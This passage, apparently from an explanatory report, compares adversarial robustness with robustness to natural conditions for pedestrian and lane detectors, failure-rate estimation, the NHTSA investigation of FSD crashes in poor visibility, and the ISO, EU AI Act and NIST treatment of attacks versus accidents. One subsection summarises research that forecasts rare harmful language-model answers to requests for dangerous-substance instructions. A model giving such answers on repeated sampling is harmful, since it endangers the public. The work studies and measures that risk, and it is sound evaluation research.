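A search can only find the worst image that its generator makes, and that image may not resemble real weather. In Pettersen and Zhu's snow test, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply between 0 and 2.5% severity and then recovered as the snow got heavier. Real snowfall is unlikely to have this effect, and Pettersen and Zhu attribute it to the program that adds the snow, since every detector reacted at the same point. The low first-failure levels for snow may therefore come largely from the program.

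It also isn't enough for simulated images to look realistic to people. A hundred participants rated the naturalness of LanEvil++ images at 3.89 out of 5, almost the same as real photographs (3.98). Yet lane detectors trained on real roads scored 9 to 15 F1 points higher on the simulated test set after fine-tuning on simulated images that contained no illusions, so some of their earlier errors must have come from unfamiliarity with the simulator. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in their main results by training the lane detectors on simulated images from the start.

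Checking a fog generator against reality is difficult because few labelled photographs of real fog exist. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a test set of real foggy scenes, has only 101 images. The paper also describes Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used synthetic set whose fog is equally dense everywhere in the scene. A search over that density can't find a failure that occurs only when a patch of thick fog hides one side of the road.

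Even with a faithful generator, the range Δ has to match the conditions in which the car will drive. Robey and colleagues' eight numbers have no units, and Pettersen and Zhu's percentages don't correspond to metres of visibility or millimetres of rain, so an engineer can't tell how common 70% fog is, or whether it ever occurs.

The darkness test shows how a worst-case search can go wrong. The four detectors remained stable until the images were 90 to 95% darker, then failed because there was hardly any light left. A car with its headlights on would not normally record such images, so the worst case lies outside the real range. Pettersen and Zhu infer that the detectors can work at night, but night-time tests suggest otherwise. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors trained on clear daytime images lost more than 75% of their performance on buses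 at night, and performance on pedestrians also fell more at night than in fog or snow. The two studies used different detectors and datasets, but uniform darkening also leaves out headlights, glare and deep shadow, and extending the range to complete blackness would not add them.

### When the label or the search is wrong

Changing the conditions can also change the right answer. *The Constant Eye* uses the same recorded human path and scoring rules for every style. That makes sense for a vintage-photo effect, which doesn't change how anyone should drive. But a careful driver would slow down in heavy snow, and a planner that did so would lose progress points. On altered images, the ordinary GTRS-Dense planner's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, while its collision score fell only from 99.0 to 97.7. The published scores are averages over all the unseen styles, so we can't tell from them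 how much of the lost progress was sensible caution.

For the pedestrian detector, the difficulty is very thick fog. The label "pedestrian" is still correct because a person is on the road, but the photograph may not contain enough information for anyone to tell. If Δ includes such images, the search will always find them. They are a reason for the car to slow down or stop. Training the detector to answer "pedestrian" on a blank grey image would only teach it to give false alarms.

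Finally, a search that finds no failure may have been too weak, just like a failed attack. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* criticises ViewFool for failing to discover diverse adversarial viewpoints. A model could therefore classify an object correctly from the viewpoints ViewFool finds and misclassify it from others. Model-based robust training often doesn't give an image the hardest of its own k random settings, because the published pseudocode adds up the loss over a whole batch and keeps the set of settings with the highest total.

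Fixed steps can miss failures between them, as in the fog example. Pettersen and Zhu point out that a faster search, which repeatedly halves the range, would be valid only if a detector that fails at one severity also fails at every higher one, and nobody has established this. The pedestrian in the light coat may be a counterexample, since the coat disappears in light fog and reappears in denser fog.

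Searching one factor at a time also misses the worst case when conditions make each other worse. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog and a low sun had the greatest effect on driving perception, and that performance dropped when bad weather coincided with partly hidden objects. In LanEvil++, the lane detector GANet lost about 7.5 points of accuracy with one type of illusion and 8.9 with two, though this comparison used only 100 images per pair. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied five environmental factors separately and in combinations of up to three. Searching combinations requires many more tests but is closer to real driving, where conditions such as a wet road and a setting sun can occur together.

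### Why ImageNet-A became easier

The engineer can search existing photographs instead of generating new images. Video tests do this by scoring a model on the worst of several neighbouring frames. The best-known example for single images is ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Because the photographs are real and people have checked the labels, ImageNet-A avoids the problems with simulated snow and redrawn scenes.

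This way of choosing images, called adversarial filtering, searches for the failures of one network. DenseNet-121 also got nearly all of the images wrong, which suggested that the failures were general. But Taori and colleagues found that among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

Filtering alone can produce much of this effect. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of ordinary ImageNet images wrong. Suppose a researcher keeps only those images, and better networks correct some of ResNet-50's mistakes without making new ones. ResNet-50 then scores 0% on the filtered set, and a network that is one point more accurate on the full set gets 1/23.9 of the filtered set right, or about 4.2%. Each further point on the full set adds another 4.2 points on the filtered set, even if only the network's ordinary accuracy has improved.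 The real relation is about twice as steep, so filtering can't be the whole explanation. ImageNet-A also covers only 200 classes, and its photographs come from a different collection.

The same thing could happen with the pedestrian detector. If the engineer collects street photographs that the current version misses, that version will score zero on them. The next version will almost certainly do better, even if it is the same network retrained from a different random start, because some of the old mistakes were specific to one training run. The collection is still useful for diagnosing faults and checking that they don't return. To compare the two versions fairly, the engineer would have to choose photographs without using either detector, or run a new search of equal strength against each. These searches still wouldn't measure how often the car will meet the conditions they find.

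## From the existence of a failure to its probability in operation

To turn a list of failures into a failure rate, the engineer needs the operating distribution, meaning the inputs the detector will meet on the road and how often each kind occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, define the failure rate λ as the probability that a model misclassifies the next input. With E for the error set and Op for the operating distribution,

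λ = P[x ∈ E], with x drawn from Op.

An attack or a proof gives information about E near a test image but none about Op, so neither gives λ by itself.

### The coverage bound

Proofs do limit the failure rate if the engineer also knows how often operating inputs fall in the regions they cover. Suppose that the engineer has proved the model correct on every input in a region U. Then:

1. Every operating input lies either inside or outside U, so λ = P[x ∈ E and x ∈ U] + P[x ∈ E and x ∉ U].
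2. U contains no errors, so P[x ∈ E and x ∈ U] = 0.
3. Errors outside U can't be more common than inputs outside U.
4. Therefore λ ≤ P[x ∉ U].

If U contains 99% of operating inputs and the model is correct on all of U, it fails on at most 1% of operating inputs. The proof alone can't support a lower limit, because the model could be wrong on every input outside U. A certified radius guarantees only that the answers inside U are constant, so their correctness must be shown separately.

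Estimating P[x ∉ U] doesn't require labels. The engineer can record random frames on the road and count how many fall outside U. If 300 independent frames all fall inside, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of operating inputs lie outside. This could work well for a system that takes only a few numbers as input, because a manageable set of small regions can cover all the possible inputs.

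### Why proofs cover so few images

For an image model, U is usually a collection of small balls around tested images, and new images rarely fall inside one. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.220, about seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They wanted to show that a model can in principle be both accurate and robust, so they did not measure distances to training images of the same class.

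*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) found that the nearest training image belonged to the wrong class for about 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images. (The paper's table labels this figure as accuracy, but its text describes a high error rate, and the corresponding 95% for CIFAR-100 would be an implausibly high accuracy for such a crude method.) Those test images must be at least 0.22 from every training image. Even with a proof for a ball of radius 8/255 around every training image, at least 82% of new images would fall outside U, so the coverage bound would be at least 82%. In contrast, counting errors on labelled test images gave a rate of 4.8% for the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues.

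Larger balls don't solve the problem. The two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so the balls around them would overlap at any radius above 0.106, and no model can give both correct answers in the overlap. A radius of 0.106 is less than half of what is needed to reach the 82%.

More training data helps only slowly. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) relies on the fact that the distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour of the same class shrinks to zero as the number of training images goes to infinity. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) calculates that points on a regular grid can be at most 2δ/√k apart if ℓ2 balls of radius δ around them are to cover a flat k-dimensional region. If street photographs varied in only ten directions, over a range of 5 in each, balls of radius 0.5 would need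 a spacing of at most 0.32, which requires about 16 points along each direction and about a trillion in total.

Real test images are not weighted averages of training images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that moving a CIFAR-10 or MNIST test image to the nearest such average changed it noticeably, and that the nearest training image was considerably farther from the test image than that average was.

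A proof can also cover a large region that has almost no probability. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) describes networks with provably low confidence throughout large balls around images of random noise. None of the 200 balls checked for each dataset contained a training or test image.

Each proof also applies to only one trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports very large differences in certified robustness between networks trained from different random seeds, so the engineer would have to repeat the proofs after each retraining.

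### Two detectors with opposite test results

Suppose 2% of the car camera's images of pedestrians are foggy, and the engineer can choose between two detectors.

Model A has a flat decision boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.043 from every image. An attack with a budget of 0.5 therefore always succeeds. The camera adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, and by the half-space formula this noise pushes an image across the boundary with probability Φ(−4.3), or about once in 100,000 images. Model A makes no other errors.

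Model B is provably correct within 0.5 of every clear photograph, but it misses 20% of pedestrians in fog.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness on clear photographs | 0% | 100% |
| Pedestrians missed in clear weather | 0.001% | 0% |
| Pedestrians missed in fog | 0.001% | 20% |
| Failure rate in operation | 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.00001 = 0.00001 | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 |

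Model B has the perfect adversarial score, but it misses one pedestrian in 250, which is 400 times model A's rate of one in 100,000. Model B would be the safer choice only where fog makes up less than one image in 20,000.

The coverage bound holds for model B but is loose. If model B's proved region contained all clear-weather images, the bound would be 2%, the share of images that are foggy. This is five times the true failure rate of 0.4%.

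### How much of a neighbourhood fails

Under adversarial robustness, a neighbourhood with one error counts the same as one full of errors. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model answers correctly when an input it receives in operation falls within the neighbourhood. Under sensor noise, model A has a probabilistic robustness of 99.999%, although its adversarial robustness is zero. Robey presents training for probabilistic robustness as a way to balance average-case and worst-case performance.

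*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) measured a similar quantity, the share of natural variants of an image that a network classifies correctly. This share was below one half for 20% of CIFAR-10 test images. For 60% of CIFAR-10 images, it differed by less than 0.2 between any two networks. Poor robustness on an image may therefore come from the image as much as from the network, in which case switching networks would not remove it.

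Such a figure depends on how the tester draws the variants. If the tester makes all rotations up to 30 degrees equally likely but a car's camera rarely tilts by more than two, the result will be too pessimistic for that car.

### Adding up local results by frequency

Zhao and colleagues combine probabilistic robustness across many neighbourhoods to estimate the failure rate of a whole model:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough for each to have a single correct label.
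2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an operating input falls in cell i, using data from actual use, which can be unlabelled.
3. Estimate the failure rate λᵢ within cell i by testing random inputs from it.
4. Add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ·λᵢ.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on a task in which each input is a pair of numbers, and 62,500 cells covered the whole input space. For CIFAR-10, halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 values would give a number of cells with 925 digits, so they compressed each image to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 most probable cells. They suggest that a cautious engineer could assume a failure rate of 100% in untested cells. Like the coverage bound, this adds the probability that an input lands in an untested cell to the estimate.

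The method estimated a failure rate of 23.4% for a CIFAR-10 network whose ordinary test error was only 8.5%. It assumes that the data represent the operating distribution. If the test set does, 8.5% is a fair estimate of λ, and most of the difference must come from other parts of the method, such as the compression and the random changes added to each image. Zhao and colleagues also assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which may not hold for images from real cameras.

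Cells without data cause a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues label such a cell by majority vote among the model's own answers, assuming that the model does better than random guessing everywhere. If a detector missed every pedestrian in a certain kind of fog and the data contained no such fog, the vote would label those cells "no pedestrian", and the estimated failure rate there would be zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that regions where the model does worse than guessing need another method, such as human labelling.

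*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which develops the method further, predicts that most empty cells will never be filled, because few of them correspond to physically plausible images. That makes the empty cells less worrying, but the engineer still has to estimate which ones matter. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that inferring a distribution from a negligible fraction of the possible inputs can introduce errors. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead describes the inputs with a probabilistic program. This makes the assumed distribution explicit, but the results are only as realistic as the program.

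Even a rough estimate of the operating distribution can help direct a search for errors. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for errors that are relatively likely in use, because a search that ignores likelihood may use up its tests on errors that will hardly ever occur.

### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

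Random testing estimates the failure rate without bias and without any cells, but it is slow when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars must have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, and checking this by random testing takes at least 100 million miles of driving. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident.

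Importance sampling saves time by testing mostly under difficult conditions and then reweighting the results. If condition x has probability p(x) in operation and q(x) in the tests, each failure under x counts with weight p(x)/q(x). The weighted average over all tests is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in operation, as long as every condition in which failures can occur has some chance of being tested.

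Suppose the engineer tests model B on 1,000 images, half of them foggy. Each failure in fog has weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. With 100 failures among the 500 foggy images, the estimate is 100 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.004, which is the correct rate. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about 20 foggy ones and four failures. The typical error would be about half the estimate for the random sample, compared with a tenth for the weighted test.

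To find the difficult conditions, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures from the records of earlier, weaker versions of the system, which had failed more often. They then favoured conditions with a high predicted risk when testing the system. They tried this on a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, where it meant falling over.

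| | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs to find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided runs to find one failure (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Random runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided runs to estimate the failure rate | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. For the car, guidance made finding a failure about 200 times faster but estimating the rate only about 14 times faster. To estimate the rate, the tester has to sample all the important kinds of failure, whereas finding one failure is enough to prove that failures exist.

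The method assumes a fixed distribution of conditions that the tester can sample. It also works well only if the weaker versions failed in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor greatly underrates a dangerous condition, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate.

An engineer can estimate p(x) for a fog density from weather records, but nobody knows how likely a camera is to record an image that PGD has altered pixel by pixel. Without that probability as a weight, the engineer can't convert the success rate of a PGD attack into a failure rate in operation.

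### Forecasting rare language model behaviours

Rare failures are also a problem for language models, because developers may test a model on a few thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that may not have occurred in testing. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal on one attempt may get a harmful answer on another. The forecast uses each query's probability of getting a harmful answer, p, which can be measured even when every sampled answer was harmless.

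A failure that is rare on any one query can become likely over many. If query i has probability pᵢ of getting a harmful answer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer to n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries with a probability of one in a million each, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share S of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line for high scores:

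log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to find the score that only one query in, say, 90,000 would exceed.

In experiments on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. When they forecast the highest p among all deployment queries across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

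The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the line continues beyond the tested range. If the test leaves out an entire kind of request, the forecast does not account for failures on those requests. The misuse experiments also assume that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

### Why attacks have no stable frequency

The weather doesn't depend on which images a detector gets wrong. If the engineer improves model B in fog, the share of foggy images stays at 2% and the failure rate falls. An attacker, however, chooses inputs because the model gets them wrong, so the distribution of attacks changes when the model's errors change.

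Suppose attackers alter a fraction *a* of the clear-weather images, using changes within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Model A's failure rate rises to about *a* + 0.00001, while model B's stays at 0.004. Model A is then safer only if *a* is below about 0.004, but the engineer can't look up *a* like the frequency of fog. *a* may be zero until someone publishes an attack that works on every car with the same detector, and then rise quickly. If the company switches to model B, attackers have no reason to keep making these changes and may try larger ones or attack in fog.

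Hagai and Weiss show that an attacker may need only a small change of method to defeat a robust model. They tested a CIFAR-10 model that was quite robust to the ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 used in its training. Its accuracy under attack fell below 5% when they instead allowed any change with an ℓ2 length of up to √d × 8/255, where d is the number of pixel values. The new limit allows all the old changes and many others that people still can't see. A success rate measured against the old attack would be useless for predicting the rate once attackers switched.

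Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly see regular street signs and rarely adversarial ones. This is a good reason not to give up much ordinary accuracy for adversarial robustness. However, past attacks may have been rare because people lacked the motive or knowledge to carry them out, and either can change even if the roads and weather stay the same.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

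Field records can show that natural conditions matter, but they rarely contain enough information to calculate a failure rate. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's reporting, the investigation covers about 3.2 million US cars that have used FSD. It includes nine crashes in which the system was engaged and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' performance. One of these crashes was fatal and another caused injury.

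The case is in engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes it or seeks a recall. In July 2026 the agency demanded material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", with a deadline of 12 August. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) still described the investigation as under way on 5 December.

These crashes are evidence of a possible weakness under glare, fog and dust, and the reported accounts involve no attacker. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million cars would not give a failure rate, because many of those cars may hardly ever have used FSD in poor visibility. The engineer would need the distance driven with FSD in such conditions. If the cars had driven a billion miles with FSD and 2% of those miles were in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean one per 2.2 million miles in poor visibility. At 10%, it would be one per 11 million. To judge whether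 either rate was high, the engineer would also need the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions.

Crashes also differ from perception failures, because a driver may brake in time after a failure, and a crash with FSD engaged may have a cause other than the cameras. Public records may not show whether a perception failure occurred. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about three further fatal crashes, which were not specifically linked to poor visibility.

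NHTSA does not treat every reported malfunction as a serious risk. In July 2026 it closed an evaluation, begun in 2022, of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

The engineer could collect better data on the pedestrian detector by recording how many pedestrians the test cars pass at each level of visibility. People would have to label a random sample of these encounters, including uneventful ones, because a log of crashes and emergency braking would leave out every pedestrian the detector missed who was outside the car's path.

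## How standards and laws divide accidents from attacks

A company selling a pedestrian detector has to show regulators and customers how it handled both poor visibility and attackers. Most standards and laws cover accidents and attacks in separate documents or clauses. But several define "robustness" so broadly that a company could use the same test result as evidence for both.

### Road vehicles

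The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for three ways a car's pedestrian detector can fail. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function was badly specified or performs too poorly, as when a detector misses people in fog. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, which includes deliberate attempts to deceive the detector.

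The scope of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so an image that someone has altered to fool a detector falls under ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 still covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting the system too much.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), also behind a paywall, adds guidance on the safety of AI in cars. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that the document lists robustness and generalisation as separate model properties and recommends robustness testing. "Robustness testing" could mean either a test in fog or a PGD attack, so a test report has to specify which one the engineer ran.

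The safety and cybersecurity standards also rate risks differently. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 rates how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure), and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack's impact and feasibility. Engineers can estimate exposure to fog from weather records, but the feasibility of an attack depends on the skill, equipment and access it requires.

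Pavlitska and colleagues combined a hazard analysis and a threat analysis for a car's perception system, and their results show how easily accidents and attacks get mixed up. In the hazard analysis, their example of poor robustness is a crash caused by "crafted adversarial inputs", which is an attack. In the threat analysis, they include an unseen object that makes the network fail, and they rate the feasibility as medium because such an input is rare. Rarity is a good reason for a low exposure rating, but it is weak evidence about feasibility, because an attacker could build the rare object and put it on the road.

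### General standards for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on functional safety and AI, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. Its full text is paywalled, but its public contents list includes a heading on resilience to adversarial and malicious inputs, next to one on problems caused by the environment. A safety document can therefore cover attacks while treating them as a separate problem from a changing environment. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists a newer series on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as still in development in July 2026.

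The ISO/IEC 24029 series divides neural network robustness by method instead of by cause. Part 1, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*, gives background on existing methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes as a way "to prove robustness properties". Part 3, an ISO/IEC draft, covers statistical methods. The full standards are behind a paywall.

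ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary for this series, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Those circumstances can include fog, a worn sensor and an attacker. No test can cover all of them, so an engineer can't tell from the definition what to test.

A certified radius proves stability, one of the properties in Part 2, for inputs near one image. The engineer could submit this proof in either a security file or a safety file. In the security file, it would be evidence that the model resists attackers who can make only small changes. In the safety file, it would be evidence that the model tolerates faint sensor noise, but not that it tolerates fog.

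The usual way of measuring robustness has the same ambiguity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that researchers typically compare accuracy on ordinary data with accuracy on a changed test set, which may contain either shifted data or adversarial examples. A reported five-point drop in accuracy means little unless readers know which kind of data the changed set contained.

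### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table compares the Act's paragraphs on robustness and cybersecurity, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

| | Article 15(4), robustness | Article 15(5), cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment | Attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities |
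| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | Technical and organisational, possibly including backup or fail-safe plans | Technical solutions, including measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks |
| Problems it names | Feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws |

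Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. On this reading, natural distribution shift and noise fall under robustness, and what researchers call adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity. The Act's definition of adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" supports this reading.

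Intent can therefore decide which paragraph applies to a given image. Suppose the pattern on a jacket hides its wearer from a pedestrian detector. Paragraph 5 applies if somebody designed the pattern for that purpose, and paragraph 4 applies if a clothing company chose it because it looked good. The image and the detector's mistake are the same in both cases.

Nolte and colleagues conclude from the wording that the duty is also stricter for robustness, perhaps because providers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. Providers can't prevent fog, for example, but they can measure how often it occurs and tell users not to rely on the system in it. The difference may be small in practice, because the Act accepts some remaining risk under both paragraphs and expects providers to balance its requirements against one another.

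Paragraph 4 also allows a provider to improve robustness without changing the neural network. The Act regulates whole systems, and a radar that still detects people when the camera can't see them could count as a backup. A test of the network alone would miss this benefit. It would also miss a fault in another component, so Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component before combining the results.

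The Act did not always separate the two causes. Nolte and colleagues trace the wording to the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, which placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved this resilience to cybersecurity. Recital 27, in the Act's explanatory introduction, still describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance.

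Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, covers both accidental and deliberate causes of harm. The AI Act accepts certificates under that law as evidence of cybersecurity, to the extent that they cover the AI Act's own requirements. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict, because the AI Act assigns accidental causes to robustness. A cybersecurity certificate could therefore include tests of accidental failures that the AI Act requires under robustness.

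### When the duties apply, and to which detectors

Article 15 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. It dates from 8 July 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, entered into force on 27 July. The new dates are:

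- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as certain systems in education, employment and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date get a grace period. A manufacturer can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

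Even after these dates, Article 15 will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in a car. EU type-approval law for cars is listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the AI Act, not including Article 15, apply to products under that section. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the vehicle laws, but those rules may not copy the wording of Article 15.

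Article 15 could apply to a similar detector with a different use. Annex III includes safety components used to manage road traffic. A roadside camera system that keeps the lights red while somebody is still crossing could count as one, and its provider would then have to meet both paragraphs from December 2027.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B, which affects, for example, detectors in autonomous forklifts. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

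Recital 37 of the 2026 Omnibus amendment lists "poor robustness or accuracy" separately from "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties". The amendment therefore keeps the division in Article 15 but does not resolve the older wording of recital 27.

### European standards in late 2026

Article 15 contains no test methods or pass marks. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. A provider doesn't have to use them, but a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

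The Commission requested these standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. By then, only one harmonised standard was available, for quality management, and there were still none for robustness or cybersecurity. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the quality management standard on 19 October.

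Work on standards for attacks is further along than work on standards for accidents. CEN and CENELEC released a draft cybersecurity standard, *oSIST prEN 18282:2026* (CEN/CENELEC, 2026), for public comment in May 2026. The robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, became a separate project only on 4 August, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards body DIN. That was 16 months before the earliest date the duty will apply.

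An earlier plan combined accuracy and robustness in one document, although StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* shows that the Commission had requested them as separate items. Accuracy now has its own part too, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, but DIN still lists a draft called "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency.

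For now, providers can use non-binding advice such as the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which refers to the earlier combined document. They may find it hard to follow how the final standards are developing. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

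The cybersecurity draft supports only Article 15(5) and, according to its introduction, does not replace requirements outside cybersecurity. It includes clauses on identifying relevant adversarial attacks, designing the tests, stating what the attacker knows, and setting acceptance criteria. The content of those clauses is behind a paywall, and DIN (2026) sells the draft from €149.80. A free sample contains the contents list, the scope and some definitions.

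One of those definitions makes the Act's distinction between accidents and attacks less clear. CEN/CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition does not require an attacker or intent, so it would cover a trace of haze or sensor noise that made a detector miss somebody. It might not cover a large printed patch designed to fool the detector, because the perturbation is not small.

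A note to the draft's definition of an adversarial example adds that attacks rely on "carefully crafting or selecting" such examples, and a separate definition of model evasion does require an attacker, so the draft as a whole is clearly about security. But a provider who read only the first definition could present a noise test as a security test, or an attack test as evidence about noise. The final text could prevent this by defining an adversarial example as an input that somebody has designed or selected to cause an error.

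### NIST and European aviation guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the two subjects in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which has different headings for systems that are "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". The framework discusses robustness under reliability and adversarial examples under security. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances".

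The headings still overlap. NIST describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use. A sudden fog bank could fit both that description and the definition of robustness, so an engineer following the framework still has to decide which heading to report fog tests under.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks. It classifies them by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the model's life. An attacker's small pixel change to a trained model's input is an evasion attack. Fog falls outside the classification because it involves no attacker. According to the report, improving adversarial robustness may also lower accuracy, which gives security engineers a reason to consult the people responsible for ordinary performance.

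The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines robustness broadly in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), as maintaining performance "under all foreseeable conditions". For a model, the paper distinguishes stability under small variations in the input from robustness in adverse conditions. It has a separate objective for information security risks that affect safety.

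Under this scheme, a certified radius would be evidence of stability, and a test in fog would be evidence of robustness in adverse conditions. A good result for one couldn't make up for missing evidence of the other. The scheme classifies changes by kind rather than by intent, so it would also work for the jacket whose pattern hides its wearer.

The AI Act also applies to aviation mainly through other rules. The Digital Omnibus corrected the EU's aviation law so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in more of the rules it adopts. Aviation rules may therefore have to accommodate both EASA's meaning of "robustness" and the narrower one in Article 15(4).

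### The case for a shared heading and for separate ones

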